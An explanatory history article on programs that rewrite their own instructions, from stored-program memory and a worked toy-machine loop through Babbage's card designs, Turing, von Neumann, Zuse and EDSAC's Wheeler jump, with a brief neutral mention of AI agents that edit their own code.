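# Programs that rewrite their own instructions

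## What does it mean for a program to change its own instructions?

A self-modifying program changes the instructions it will later execute. It may overwrite some of them, produce new ones while it runs, or write a complete replacement for itself. Almost every computer permits this in principle because it uses stored programs, which are held in the same kind of memory as the data they work on, and in the same form. Programs of the late 1940s routinely rewrote their own instructions to work through a list of numbers. Web browsers now generate machine code while a page is open, and some AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks over many steps) edit the code they run on. Logicians and AI researchers have worked for years on the harder question of whether a system could have good reason to trust the version of itself that it is about to create.

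### Cells, codes and the fetch-execute cycle

A computer's memory is a long row of cells. Each cell has an address, which is a number that identifies it, and holds another number, its content. Princeton University's *TOY Machine*, an imaginary computer for teaching, has 256 cells and 16 registers, which are small, fast stores where the arithmetic happens.

An instruction is also a number. The machine's designer chooses a code in which some digits specify the operation and the others specify what to apply it to. On the Princeton machine, whose numbers are written in base 16, the word 1462 is both the decimal number 5,218 and the instruction "add the contents of registers 6 and 2 and put the result in register 4".

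The processor runs a program by repeating a short cycle. It keeps a number called the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. In each cycle, it fetches the number stored at that address, adds one to the counter, decodes the fetched number and carries out the operation. Some instructions, called jumps, change the counter, and a jump backwards makes a loop.

Nothing inside a memory cell marks its content as an instruction or as data. In 1946, Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that one memory can hold both numbers and instructions if the instructions are coded as numbers and the machine can tell the two apart. In the usual method, as Princeton University explains it, a word counts as an instruction when the program counter points to it and as data when an instruction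 refers to it. The same cell can be data at one moment and an instruction the next, so a program can load one of its own instructions, do arithmetic on it and put it back.

Beginners sometimes write programs that change their own instructions by accident. The teaching site 101 Computing gives a five-line example for the Little Man Computer, a classroom model with a hundred memory cells and decimal instruction codes. The program is meant to read a number, store it in cell 3, read a second number, store it in cell 4 and halt. But the program itself occupies cells 0 to 4, so the first number overwrites the instruction in cell 3 that should have stored the second. If the first number is 999, the processor fetches 999 from cell 3 and tries to execute it.

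### A loop that edits its own ADD instruction

A small machine is enough to show the deliberate version in full. Suppose it has 100 cells, numbered 00 to 99, each holding a three-digit number, and a single register, the accumulator, which can also go below zero. The first digit of an instruction gives the operation and the last two give an address. There are six operations:

| Code | Operation |
|---|---|
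| 0 | halt |
| 1 | load the cell's content into the accumulator |
| 2 | store the accumulator in the cell |
| 3 | add the cell's content to the accumulator |
| 4 | subtract the cell's content from the accumulator |
| 5 | jump to the cell if the accumulator is below zero |

(Codes 1 to 4 match the Little Man Computer in Allen, in *LMC Indirection Tricks*, a set of course notes.)

Suppose a program has to add up three numbers in cells 20, 21 and 22. Each ADD instruction names one fixed cell. Three ADDs would be enough for three numbers, but a list of eighty would need eighty, and the program and the list would no longer fit in memory together. A loop needs only one ADD, provided that its address goes up by one on each pass. Here is the program, with its data below it. All other cells hold 000.

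| Cell | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 133 | load zero |
| 01 | 230 | store it as the total |
| 02 | 130 | load the total |
| 03 | 320 | **add cell 20** |
| 04 | 230 | store the new total |
| 05 | 103 | load the content of cell 03 |
| 06 | 331 | add one |
| 07 | 203 | store the result back in cell 03 |
| 08 | 432 | subtract 323 |
| 09 | 502 | if the answer is below zero, go back to cell 02 |
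| 10 | 000 | halt |
| 20–22 | 005, 012, 007 | the list |
| 23 | 040 | an unrelated number |
| 30 | 000 | the total |
| 31–33 | 001, 323, 000 | constants |

On the first pass the processor reaches cell 03, fetches 320 as an instruction and adds the 5 from cell 20. Two steps later, at cell 05, it loads the same 320 as a plain number. It adds one, gets 321 and writes that back to cell 03. Subtracting 323 leaves −2, so the processor jumps back to cell 02. When it next comes to cell 03, the instruction there is "add cell 21". After two passes the program in memory differs by one digit from the program that the programmer entered:

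| | Cell 03 | Cell 30 (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 320 (add cell 20) | 000 |
| After one pass | 321 (add cell 21) | 005 |
| After two passes | 322 (add cell 22) | 017 |
| After three passes, at the halt | 323 (add cell 23) | 024 |

The answer, 24, is right. Suppose someone sets the program counter back to cell 00 and runs the program again. The first two instructions clear the total, but nothing restores cell 03, which still contains 323. The processor adds the unrelated 40 from cell 23, raises the instruction to 324, and halts because 324 minus 323 is not below zero. The total is now 40 instead of 24, even though the list is the same and the machine has followed every instruction correctly. There is no error message.

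Any value from 323 upwards ends the loop. If the programmer had tested for exactly 323, the second run would have missed it and kept adding cells, including the running total, as far as cell 99. Adding 1 to the instruction 399 would then have produced 400, which means "subtract cell 00", because arithmetic on an instruction can carry from the address into the operation.

The solution is to keep an untouched copy of the original instruction. Peskin (2025), in *Computer Simulation of a Computer*, does this in a program that finds the smallest number in a list. One cell permanently holds a "load" instruction containing the address where the list begins. On every pass, the program adds the current position in the list to a copy of this instruction and writes the result where the processor will soon read it. Allen builds load and store instructions in the same way. Changes left by an earlier run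 have no effect because the program overwrites them before the processor reaches them.

Changing only the part of an instruction that specifies which cell it refers to is called address modification, and on some real machines programmers had no alternative. EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, at first lacked an index register, a register whose content the processor adds to an address automatically. A listing in the IET's *Programming the EDSAC* (2022) sums a list as the toy program does, except that it adds two to the instruction on each pass. The lowest binary digit of an EDSAC instruction was used for something else and the address started at the next digit, so adding one to the address meant adding two to the whole word.

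It is easy to make small mistakes in such programs. 101 Computing gives a short loop that deliberately adds one to its own store instruction to fill memory with 999. The site describes the loop as starting from cell 10, but as written it adds one before storing anything, so the first cell it fills is cell 11.

### Overwriting, generating and replacing

The list-adding loop overwrites instructions in place. A program can also leave its instructions unchanged, write new ones into free cells and jump to them. On the toy machine, it could put 133, 320, 321, 322, 230 and 000 into cells 50 to 55 and then jump to cell 50. Those six instructions add up the same list without a loop. Much modern software depends on this method. A compiler translates the text a programmer writes into machine instructions, normally before anyone runs the result. A just-in-time compiler translates while the program is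 running and executes the new instructions immediately.

A program can also write a whole new version of itself, called its successor, then start that version and stop. An application that updates itself overnight comes close, but the vendor's programmers wrote the new version. Language models have made it practical for a program to work out for itself what its successor should be. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it can write code as well as prose. By itself it only produces text. Its scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around it that make it work as an agent. A scaffold is mostly a set of files, so an agent with permission to write files can edit its own scaffold and restart from the edited copy.

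The forms differ in how much time they leave for checking the change. The processor carries out the new instruction the next time it reaches the overwritten cell, a few steps later on the toy machine. A successor exists as a complete text before it takes over, so a person can read it, or the old version can test it or try to prove something about it.

All of these differ from a program that changes only its data. The Princeton machine can add up a list without changing an instruction, because it has an operation that takes its address from a register. The instruction AC0A loads whatever cell register A currently points to. The loop adds one to register A on each pass, so the same instruction loads the next cell each time. Programs that change only their data can still adapt a good deal. A spam filter that updates its word counts will treat tomorrow's mail differently from today's, even though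 its instructions stay the same.

Whether a program is changing its own instructions depends on the interpreter, meaning the program or machine that reads instructions as data and carries them out. A processor is an interpreter built in hardware. Peskin writes one in software, a short Matlab program that fetches numbers from an array and carries out the instructions they encode. The interpreter stays the same whatever the user puts in the array. When it runs the search for the smallest number, the search program rewrites its own instructions. At the level of Matlab, a fixed program is changing some entries in an array, as many programs do. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that a program modifies itself is incomplete unless it specifies the interpreter.

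A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, are data to the processor that multiplies them, but changing them can alter anything the model does. An agent that edits its model's weights and then runs the edited version is therefore usually considered self-modifying, as is one that does the same with its scaffold. An agent's notes are harder to classify. If an agent writes "run the tests before saving" in a file, the line is data to the software that stores it, but once the scaffold copies it into the model's prompt, the model will probably act on it much as it would on an instruction from the developer.

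### Strange loops

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of circularity a strange loop. A strange loop is a system of levels in which moving from level to level leads back to the start. One of his examples is a canon by Bach that climbs from C minor to D minor, then to E minor and so on, and returns to C minor after six steps, according to Loyola Marymount University course notes on the book. Hofstadter later shortened the definition to a "level-crossing feedback loop" in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), as quoted in *Physics Today*'s review.

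The example behind both books comes from logic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules precise enough for a machine to check proofs. Hofstadter introduces the idea with a miniature system whose only letters are M, I and U. The single axiom is MI, and one of the four rules permits doubling whatever follows the M, so MI yields MII and MII yields MIIII. A machine can check each step without any information about what the letters stand for. The statements of a formal theory of arithmetic are about numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to encode the theory's own statements and proofs as numbers, so some statements about numbers are also statements about what the theory can prove. One of them amounts to the claim that it has no proof in the theory.

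A program that alters itself has a similar structure. Ordinarily, a program acts on data at the level below it. In the list-adding loop, however, going down from the program to its data leads to cell 03, which is part of the program. The course notes from LMU list computers that modify their own programs as another of the book's strange loops, next to a mention of Charles Babbage, who had long before pictured his engine "eating its own tail".

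Hofstadter wanted to use the concept to explain how a self can arise from parts that have none. The toy machine is no evidence for that account, since eleven instructions and one changing digit are enough to produce its loop. The loop also depends on a level that the program never changes, the processor with its six operation codes.

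## What did Babbage foresee?

Charles Babbage (1791–1871) was an English mathematician who spent decades designing calculating machines and never finished one. His Difference Engine was meant to calculate and print mathematical tables. His Analytical Engine, begun in 1834, was meant to carry out any sequence of arithmetical operations, and would have been the first general-purpose computer. Babbage's remark about an engine "eating its own tail" was about numbers, though Hofstadter took it to mean a machine that alters its own program. Babbage made the remark before he had designed any memory that could hold a program. In a notebook entry of July 1836, two years after the remark, he came closer to the idea of a machine that writes programs.

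### Feeding the result back

The Difference Engine used the method of differences, which reduces making a table to repeated addition. Rojas (2023), in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*, explains it with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Subtracting each square from the next gives the first differences 3, 5, 7 and 9. Subtracting each of these from the next gives the second difference, which is always 2. The table can then be extended by adding 2 to 9 to get 11, and 11 to 25 to get the next square, 36. The method works for any polynomial (an expression made of whole-number powers, such as n³ + 2n), because a polynomial's differences become constant after enough rounds of subtraction. The engine had a column of number wheels for the result and another for each order of difference, and each column added its number to its neighbour.

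Many useful functions have no constant difference. Astronomers needed tables of sines, but a polynomial can approximate the sine only over a short stretch, after which someone has to set new numbers on the machine's wheels. In *The Little Engines that Could've*, a Harvard thesis based on Babbage's manuscripts, Collier (1970) gives the example of an eight-digit table of sines at intervals of one minute of arc. A machine with a constant fourth difference and room for fifteen digits would need resetting about every two degrees. Each reset could introduce the human error that Babbage wanted the machine to remove.

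In 1822 he thought of getting round this by letting the result column change the highest difference. A machine with a single difference column is enough to show the effect. Both runs below start with a result of 1 and a difference of 1. In the first run the difference never changes, while in the second the machine sets it equal to the result after every addition.

| | Result with a constant difference | Result with feedback | Difference after feedback |
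|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one addition | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After two | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After three | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With feedback, the table runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. No polynomial produces that sequence, because its differences are again 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, however many times one subtracts.

Sines also need multiplication, because each second difference in a table of sines is a fixed multiple of an entry that the machine has just calculated. A machine able to multiply by that constant could in principle run from 0 to 90 degrees on one setting, but Babbage had no simple mechanism for doing so. The example he described in 1822 feeds back only one digit, so that the second difference is always the last digit of the next number in the table. Starting from 2, with a first difference of 0, this gives 2, 2, 4, 10, 16, 28, 48, 76. He worked the series out by hand and knew of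 no formula for it. A part of the Difference Engine assembled in 1832 had a feedback device of this kind, and according to *The Analytical Engine* (Robinson, 2015), showing it off was one of Babbage's favourite tricks at his Saturday parties. Collier considers the device useless for real tables, because it handled a single digit and could not multiply.

The phrase "the engine eating its own tail" dates from the summer of 1834, when Babbage was looking for a better way to carry numbers from one end of the machine to the other. In *The Analytical Engine* (1888), his son Henry Babbage used it for his father's proposal to arrange the columns in a circle, so that the result column would be close to the last difference and could act on it. Collier applies the phrase to the transfer of numbers, with or without the circle. He knew of only one use of it from the time, in an outline dated 30 August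 1834 for a paper that Babbage never wrote. The first sketch of the circular layout dates from shortly before 18 September, so the phrase may be slightly older than the arrangement Henry described.

Either way, only a number goes round the loop. Studs screwed into rotating barrels, much as in a musical box, determined the engine's steps. No result could move a stud, so the engine could change its data but not its instructions.

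### Three kinds of cards

The circular design soon led Babbage to a more general machine, the Analytical Engine. It was to have two main parts, which he defined in an 1837 manuscript, *On the mathematical powers of the calculating engine*. The mill would perform all operations, and the store would hold the starting numbers and the mill's results. Each column of the store was a stack of wheels, forty in the 1837 design, and each wheel held one decimal digit.

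At first Babbage meant to program the engine by setting studs in a drum by hand. On 30 June 1836 he changed to punched cards, which he took from the Jacquard loom, a machine that weaves patterns set by the holes in a string of cards. Henry Babbage describes three kinds of card. Number cards supplied the constants of a problem. Operation cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Directive cards, which his father called variable cards, specified which column of the store a number was to come from or go to. Each kind had its own string and its own roller.

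Henry's example is the formula (ab + c)d. With 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the four letters, the calculation goes like this:

| Directive cards | Operation card | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | | 2, 3, 4 and 5 go into columns 1 to 4 of the store |
| 5 and 6 | multiply | 2 and 3 go to the mill, which makes 6 |
| 7 | | 6 goes to column 5 |
| 8 and 9 | add | 6 and 4 go to the mill, which makes 10 |
| 10 | | 10 goes to column 6 |
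| 11 and 12 | multiply | 5 and 10 go to the mill, which makes 50 |
| 13 and 14 | | 50 goes to column 7, and then to the printer |

The store holds only the numbers from the four number cards and the results produced by the other seventeen. To evaluate the formula for other values, the operator changes only the number cards. Henry expected a library of reusable card sets to build up for the engine, one for each formula.

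This layout let the Analytical Engine work through a list without the address modification that later programmers used. The toy program in the previous section had to change its own ADD instruction to do this. Rojas (2024) points out in *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine* that the engine's strings of cards could advance independently. A single addition card could therefore apply to one set of addresses after another without being changed. But somebody had to punch an address card for every number on the list, because the engine had no instruction for fetching from an address it had calculated.

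Rojas has worked out how a programmer could have got round this. Suppose column C holds the number of the column the program needs. The engine subtracts one from C and tests for zero. If C is zero, it fetches column 1. If not, it subtracts one and tests again, fetching column 2 if C is now zero, and so on, with a separate stretch of cards for every column it might need. The method is very slow, but it doesn't change any of the cards.

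Results could affect the order in which the engine used its cards. Combinatorial cards, placed among the operation cards, turned the strings of cards back so that the engine repeated a sequence of operations. By February 1839, according to Collier, Babbage was considering a device that would turn the cards by a number either specified in advance or calculated by the engine. A calculated number would then have served as part of an instruction by setting how far to jump, but it could not have changed an addition card into a multiplication card.

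### Cards that punch other cards

On 10 July 1836, ten days after adopting punched cards, Babbage wrote in his notebook that he had just had "a general but very indistinct conception" of an engine that could do algebra without knowing the values of the letters. The date comes from Collier, who cites the notebook's volume and page. It is preferable to 9 July, which comes from an anniversary post by the blogger GilPress, *First (?) Mention of Computer Programs*, that introduces the entry with the word "today".

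In the entry, Babbage describes cards that direct a series of operations and then start again from the first. He thought it might be possible to make the same cards "punch others equivalent to any given number of repetitions". Suppose the series is *multiply, add* and the engine is to go through it three times. On the most natural reading, the engine would punch six new cards, *multiply, add, multiply, add, multiply, add*, which do the same work without going back. Programmers now call this unrolling a loop. Babbage added that the new cards might contain small pieces of formulae that the original cards had made.

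The computer historian Brian Randell, quoted by GilPress, held that the entry "puts beyond doubt" that Babbage had thought of having the engine do what people would now call "computing its own programs". Collier, more cautiously, called the rest of the note very obscure and judged from the surrounding entries that Babbage had in mind, among other things, eliminating unknowns from sets of equations.

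Collier's suggestion may support Randell. On this engine a formula was a set of cards, so an engine that did algebra and produced a formula as its answer could have produced it as cards ready to run, which would be a program written by a program. But the evidence supports no stronger claim than that Babbage "thought of" this, because he used the word "perhaps" twice in two sentences and described no mechanism.

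Babbage made more definite plans for an engine that punched numbers. If a calculation needed more variables than the store had columns, the engine would punch the surplus onto cards and read them back later. In 1837 he considered having it prepare a table of square roots on a hundred cards for its own use. By 1842 he had a scheme for logarithms in which the engine would ring a bell and display a number, and an attendant would fetch the matching card from a drawer. The engine would check the card by subtraction and ring a louder bell if it was the wrong one. He also wanted a machine for copying cards, so that one Analytical Engine's programs could run on another.

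Punching instructions would have been a further step. Fourmilab's *Programming Cards*, the manual for a modern emulator of the engine, explains that the kinds of card needed very different formats. A number card had ten hole positions for each of its fifty digits, while four holes would probably have been enough for an arithmetical operation. A punch built for numbers presumably could not have punched operation cards, and a person or another mechanism would have had to put the finished cards on the right roller.

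With such additions, a program could have generated new instructions and run them later, as the toy machine did when it wrote six instructions into free cells. The program still could not have overwritten an instruction in the store, because the store contained no instructions.

Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, separate early machines from modern ones on that point. They say the stored-program concept was absent from Konrad Zuse's Z3 and Z4 and from the Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator at Harvard, which all took their instructions from punched tape, and they describe the Harvard method as an echo of Babbage's cards. By the same test, the Analytical Engine was not a stored-program machine either. This is compatible with Randell's reading, which concerns where a program might come from, not where the machine keeps it.

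The Harvard machine also shows how the 1836 idea would have been useful. To repeat a block of instructions, its operators either glued the ends of the tape into a loop or punched the block onto the tape several times. A century earlier, Babbage had wondered whether the engine could punch the repeated instructions itself.

### Hofstadter's reading, and who deserves the credit

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter explained "eating its own tail" as Babbage's description of the strange loop that arises when a machine alters its own stored program. The dates rule this out, because in August 1834 Babbage had not yet separated the store from the mill and was almost two years away from punched cards. The feedback he was describing also isn't a strange loop by Hofstadter's own definition, since a number that affects another number stays on the same level. The confusion persists in LMU's course notes,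 which compare today's computers to the Analytical Engine as machines that hold stored programs.

The mistake is easy to make because Babbage considered both a machine that acts on itself and a machine that makes its own instructions. Another line from his notebooks, in which he called the Analytical Engine a locomotive that "lays down its own railway", would have suited Hofstadter better. Collier uses it as the motto of his chapter on the Engine, but does not give the surrounding passage. Even that line fits punching new cards better than rewriting old ones.

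In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an account of the engine by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, with long notes of her own. According to Babbage's son, Babbage thought the translation and notes fully covered the mathematical side of the invention. Many people credit Lovelace with the first computer program, a procedure in her Note G for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in analysis.

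Babbage had certainly written programs before that. Rojas (2023), in *The First Computer Program*, dates the earliest to 1837 and counts 26 programming examples by 1841. Collier also attributes the Bernoulli program to Babbage, but his evidence is Babbage's memoirs, which were published two decades later and whose author had an interest in claiming the credit. The program was for an engine that could not alter its operation cards, so knowing who wrote it would not help establish who first thought of self-modification.

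Lovelace's best-known remark, however, was that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing disputed this claim in 1950. Lovelace can fairly be credited with an early and influential account of what a programmable machine could do, and Babbage with numerical feedback, a machine that takes its program from cards, and one tentative note about a program that produces another. Collier found no sign that Babbage's work influenced the computers that followed, and the engineers who put instructions into rewritable memory in the 1940s had their own reasons for doing so.

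## How did instructions become something a machine could rewrite?

Babbage's engine could not alter a card once someone had punched it. The first machine that stored its instructions where it could change them was theoretical. Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, described it in 1936 in *On Computable Numbers*, while proving that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of logic are provable.

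### A program on the tape

A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol, and a scanner that examines one square at a time. The scanner can print or erase a symbol, move one square along and change its state, which Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, compares to the position of a dial. A table of instructions fixes what it does in each state. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, leaving a blank square after each digit:

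| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

Each table defines a different machine. Turing then showed that one universal machine can do the work of any other if the other machine's table is written in code on its tape. In his code, DA means the first state and DAA the second, D means a blank, DC means the symbol 0 and R means a move to the right. The first row of the table becomes DADDCRDAA. Turing also gave each letter a digit (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 5 for R), which turns the row into the number 313325311.

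Further along the tape, the universal machine keeps a record of the imitated machine's tape contents, scanner position and state. To imitate one step, it reads the current state and symbol from the record and finds the matching row in the coded table. It then copies the new symbol, the move and the next state from that row into a fresh record. To keep its place during the search, it prints markers on spare squares between the symbols and erases them afterwards.

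Turing's universal machine prints and erases symbols among the instructions it is following, but leaves the instructions as it found them. It could have used the same operations to change an instruction permanently. Copeland and Sommaruga call that a very short step, but they don't credit Turing with taking it in 1936, because his paper doesn't mention it.

### Two designs from 1945

ENIAC, an electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, first ran in 1945. Its operators programmed it by plugging in cables and setting switches, which could take three weeks. Punched tape would have been easier to prepare, but a tape reader could not have supplied instructions as fast as the circuits could carry them out. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, had by then invented a memory that stored digits as pulses circulating in a tube of mercury, and it could hold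 coded instructions as well as numbers. Maurice Wilkes, who later built the EDSAC computer, remembered influential people objecting that mixing the two was "going against nature".

The mathematician John von Neumann joined the group as a consultant in 1944 and described EDVAC, a successor to ENIAC, in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* in June 1945. He found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ", but his design still treated numbers and instructions differently. Godfrey and Hendry, in *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It*, translate his definition of the machine into modern terms. Each word of memory had 32 binary digits, the first of which was a tag that marked the word as a number (0) or an instruction (1). A program that stored a result in a word tagged as a number replaced the whole number, but one that stored a result in an instruction replaced only the 13 digits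 of its address.

The tags would have prevented the toy machine's accident, in which a carry turned "add" into "subtract", because only the address could have changed. A stray number among the instructions would also have done less harm, because the machine would have loaded it as a number instead of trying to execute it.

Programs for this machine would still have changed their own instructions constantly. Haigh, Priestley and Rope point out in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that it had no other way to step through a list, end a loop or choose between two courses of action. Its only jump was unconditional. To make a choice, a program put two addresses into two registers and used an operation that picked one according to the sign of an earlier result. It then stored the chosen address in a jump instruction just ahead, which the machine then executed. All three jobs required changing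 only the address in an instruction, which the tags allowed.

Von Neumann tested his instructions by writing a program to sort data. Knuth (1970) explains in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* that nobody doubted the machine could do arithmetic, and that sorting was a better test of whether it could control a complex process.

At a conference in 1947, ENIAC's other chief designer, John Mauchly, explained why a program would change its own instructions. A long calculation involves far too many operations for memory to hold a separate instruction for each, but the operations repeat with small variations. If one instruction can change another, the machine can produce the variations, and the operator does not have to write them all out.

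By then Turing had a more permissive design, which let a program change more than an instruction's address. He joined the National Physical Laboratory near London in 1945 to design the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and finished his report, *Proposed Electronic Calculator*, by the end of the year. He borrowed details from von Neumann's report, but wrote that keeping instructions in editable memory gave the machine "the possibility of constructing its own orders".

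Turing chose between two courses by doing arithmetic on whole instructions. Suppose an earlier calculation has set a digit D to 0 or 1. In the toy machine's code, ignoring the condition attached to its jumps, "jump to cell 50" is 550 and "jump to cell 33" is 533. The program calculates D × 550 + (1 − D) × 533, which gives 550 if D is 1 and 533 if D is 0. The machine then executes the result. The laboratory's programmers came to take this mixing of instructions and numbers for granted, and occasionally used an instruction as a constant in a calculation because it happened to have the right value.

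### Programs that write programs

Turing expected that writing instructions would never become a chore, because "any processes that are quite mechanical may be turned over to the machine itself". According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, his group wrote a library of programs in 1946 for the ACE, a computer nobody had built yet.

The next year, Turing (1947) took the idea much further in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. He asked the London Mathematical Society to imagine a machine whose first instructions could change those same instructions if good reason arose. After some time, he said, "the instructions would have altered out of all recognition". The machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its makers had wanted, but more efficiently and in a way they had not foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added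 much more by his own work, and he thought people would have to regard such a machine as intelligent. He did not explain how the machine would recognise a good reason for a change.

In Germany, the engineer Konrad Zuse arrived at some of the same ideas without knowing Turing's paper. His patent application of April 1936 contains two sentences about storing the "calculating plan", his term for a program, inside the machine. In a notebook in June 1938, he distinguished rigid plans from "living plans", in which numbers calculated along the way affect the course of the calculation. He also drew an arrow from the calculating part of the machine back to the part that held the plan.

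Zuse's notes on living plans are extremely brief, so it is hard to know what he meant by the arrow. Copeland and Sommaruga suggest that a living plan might have used a calculated number to select a subroutine and decide how long to run it, which would not require changing any instructions. They find no evidence in the notebook that Zuse had such changes in mind. His Z3 of 1941 and the later Z4 kept their instructions on punched tape, which was fast enough for their slow relays. Storing the instructions internally would have used up scarce memory.

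At the end of the war Zuse hid the Z4 under hay in a barn in the Bavarian Alps. He couldn't work on hardware there, so he wrote up the Plankalkül, a programming language. In the 1945 manuscript he discussed "calculating calculating plans", or using one program to produce another. He also imagined a special computer that would make the programs for a second one. History of Information's *Key Contributions of Konrad Zuse to the History of Computer Design* describes a simpler aid in the Z4 itself, a unit that punched program tapes from symbolic operations. Like the cards Babbage imagined his engine punching, these tapes were programs that a machine could make but not alter afterward.

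### The Wheeler jump

On 21 June 1948 a small experimental computer at the University of Manchester, known as the Baby, became the first electronic machine to run a program stored in memory it could also write to. It had 32 words of memory, and its users did not at first write programs that changed their own instructions. Nobody seems to have recorded when a program on an electronic computer first did this. Copeland and Sommaruga say only that it may have happened at Manchester before April 1949.

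Rewriting instructions soon became routine. EDSAC, whose programs added up lists the same way as the toy program, first ran in May 1949. Von Neumann's group built a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which began working in 1951. Each word of its memory held two instructions, and it had special orders for replacing just the address in one of them. The group had dropped the tags, so a program could also overwrite a whole word of instructions with an ordinary store order.

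EDSAC's programmers also used the technique to return from subroutines. A subroutine is a block of instructions that a program can use from several places. It has to end with a jump back to wherever the program left off, but that place differs from one use to the next, and EDSAC had no instruction for recording it. David Wheeler, a research student at Cambridge, solved the problem by having the subroutine write its own final jump.

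EDSAC's programmers wrote each operation as a letter, which the machine stored as a five-digit binary number. Here the main program uses a subroutine in cells 200 to 220, and the accumulator starts empty.

| Cell | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 100 | add the content of cell 100, which is this instruction, to the accumulator |
| 101 | G 200 | jump to cell 200 if the accumulator is negative |
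| 200 | A 3 | add the content of cell 3, which is always the instruction U 2 |
| 201 | T 220 | store the accumulator in cell 220 and clear it |
| 202–219 | | do the subroutine's work |
| 220 | *blank until step 201* | **E 102**: jump to cell 102 if the accumulator is not negative |

The first instruction loads a copy of itself, so the accumulator contains the address 100, which shows where the call came from. The code for A is 28, or 11100 in binary. EDSAC treated a leading 1 as a minus sign, so the accumulator is negative and the jump in cell 101 always takes place.

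At cell 200 the machine adds two instructions together. The addresses, 100 and 2, make 102. The operation codes, 28 for A and 7 for U, make 35. Five binary digits cannot hold a number above 31, so 32 drops out and leaves 3, which is the code for E. The sum of "A 100" and "U 2" is therefore "E 102", the jump that the subroutine needs. The instruction in cell 201 stores it in cell 220. When the subroutine's work is done, the machine reaches cell 220 and, if the accumulator is not negative, returns to the main program at cell 102.

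If the program calls the subroutine again from cell 150, the same steps write E 152 over the old jump. This let programmers write a subroutine once and reuse it anywhere, and EDSAC's creators built the first subroutine library.

### Why programmers gave it up

A Wheeler jump goes wrong if a subroutine calls itself. Suppose the subroutine above, called from cell 100, calls itself from cell 210. The second call replaces E 102 in cell 220 with E 212. The inner run ends and correctly jumps back to cell 212. The outer run then continues to cell 220, which still holds E 212, and jumps to cell 212 again. It repeats this loop and never returns to the main program.

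The usual remedy is a return stack, a list of return addresses kept with the data. Each call puts an address on top of the list, and each return takes the top one off, without changing any instructions. In the example, the inner run would take 212 and the outer run would find 102 underneath. The idea is older than the Wheeler jump. Turing's ACE report included routines called BURY and UNBURY for saving and recovering return points, and Zuse's 1938 notebook had a separate store for them. Stacks became common after 1960, when the programming language Algol 60 allowed procedures to call themselves.

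Lists needed a different solution, and Manchester's engineers had one almost from the start in a piece of hardware called the B-tube. Tom Kilburn, one of the Baby's two builders, wrote in 1949 that changing instructions by ordinary arithmetic was "often inconvenient and wasteful of time and storage space". Turing called it "a rather clumsy process" in his handbook for the Manchester machine's programmers. The B-tube was the first index register, and it was ready for routine use in April 1949. One digit in each instruction selected one of two lines in the tube, and the machine added the number on that line to the instruction after fetching it and before obeying it.

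On the toy machine, cell 03 would always contain 320, "add cell 20". With 0, 1 and 2 in the index register on successive passes, the machine would carry out 320, 321 and 322, while the instruction in memory stayed the same. Copeland and Sommaruga count this as a program altering its own instructions. It does not meet the definition used so far, because the program changes only a number in a register and leaves the original instruction intact for the next run.

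Indirect addressing, in which an instruction takes its address from a register or another cell, as on Princeton's teaching machine, has the same effect. Unlike the machine in the *First Draft*, the computers that engineers built also had a conditional jump, so programs could make a choice without writing an address into a jump. According to Haigh and colleagues, conditional jumps and index registers required slightly more hardware but made programs smaller, faster, and easier to write and debug.

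ENIAC is good evidence that programs don't need to rewrite their own instructions. In 1948 engineers converted it to run coded instructions from banks of switches, which a program could read but not change. Before the Baby ran its first program, the converted ENIAC had run a complex one with conditional branches, data read from calculated addresses, and a subroutine called from more than one place.

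Programs that changed their own instructions had been inconvenient, and later developments made them impractical in many settings. From the 1960s, several people could use one computer at the same time, and sharing a single copy of a program saved memory. They could not have shared the list-adding program, because if one user's run had raised cell 03 to 321, another user who had just started would have begun with the second number on the list. Manufacturers also put programs into read-only memory, where instructions cannot change. Most programming languages gave programmers no way to alter code as it ran, and Haigh and colleagues report that the profession has for decades regarded the practice as a serious breach of etiquette.

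The practice survived in software that handles other software. A loader, which copies another program into memory so that it can run, has to write instructions there, and an operating system has to overwrite old programs with new ones. In another early case, Alec Glennie described in 1953 how the Manchester computer could translate something close to ordinary algebra into its own instruction code. In all these cases, the program that writes the instructions doesn't have to change its own.

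### Who invented the stored program?

Historians still disagree about whom to credit, and about whether "stored program" is a useful term. Brian Carpenter and Robert Doran argued in 1977 that the idea comes from Turing's 1936 paper, since the universal machine takes its program from the same tape that holds its data. In their view, Turing also introduced a basic feature of what is now called the "von Neumann machine", a computer with one memory for instructions and data. Turing could treat instructions freely as numbers, which von Neumann could not do in 1945 because of his tags.

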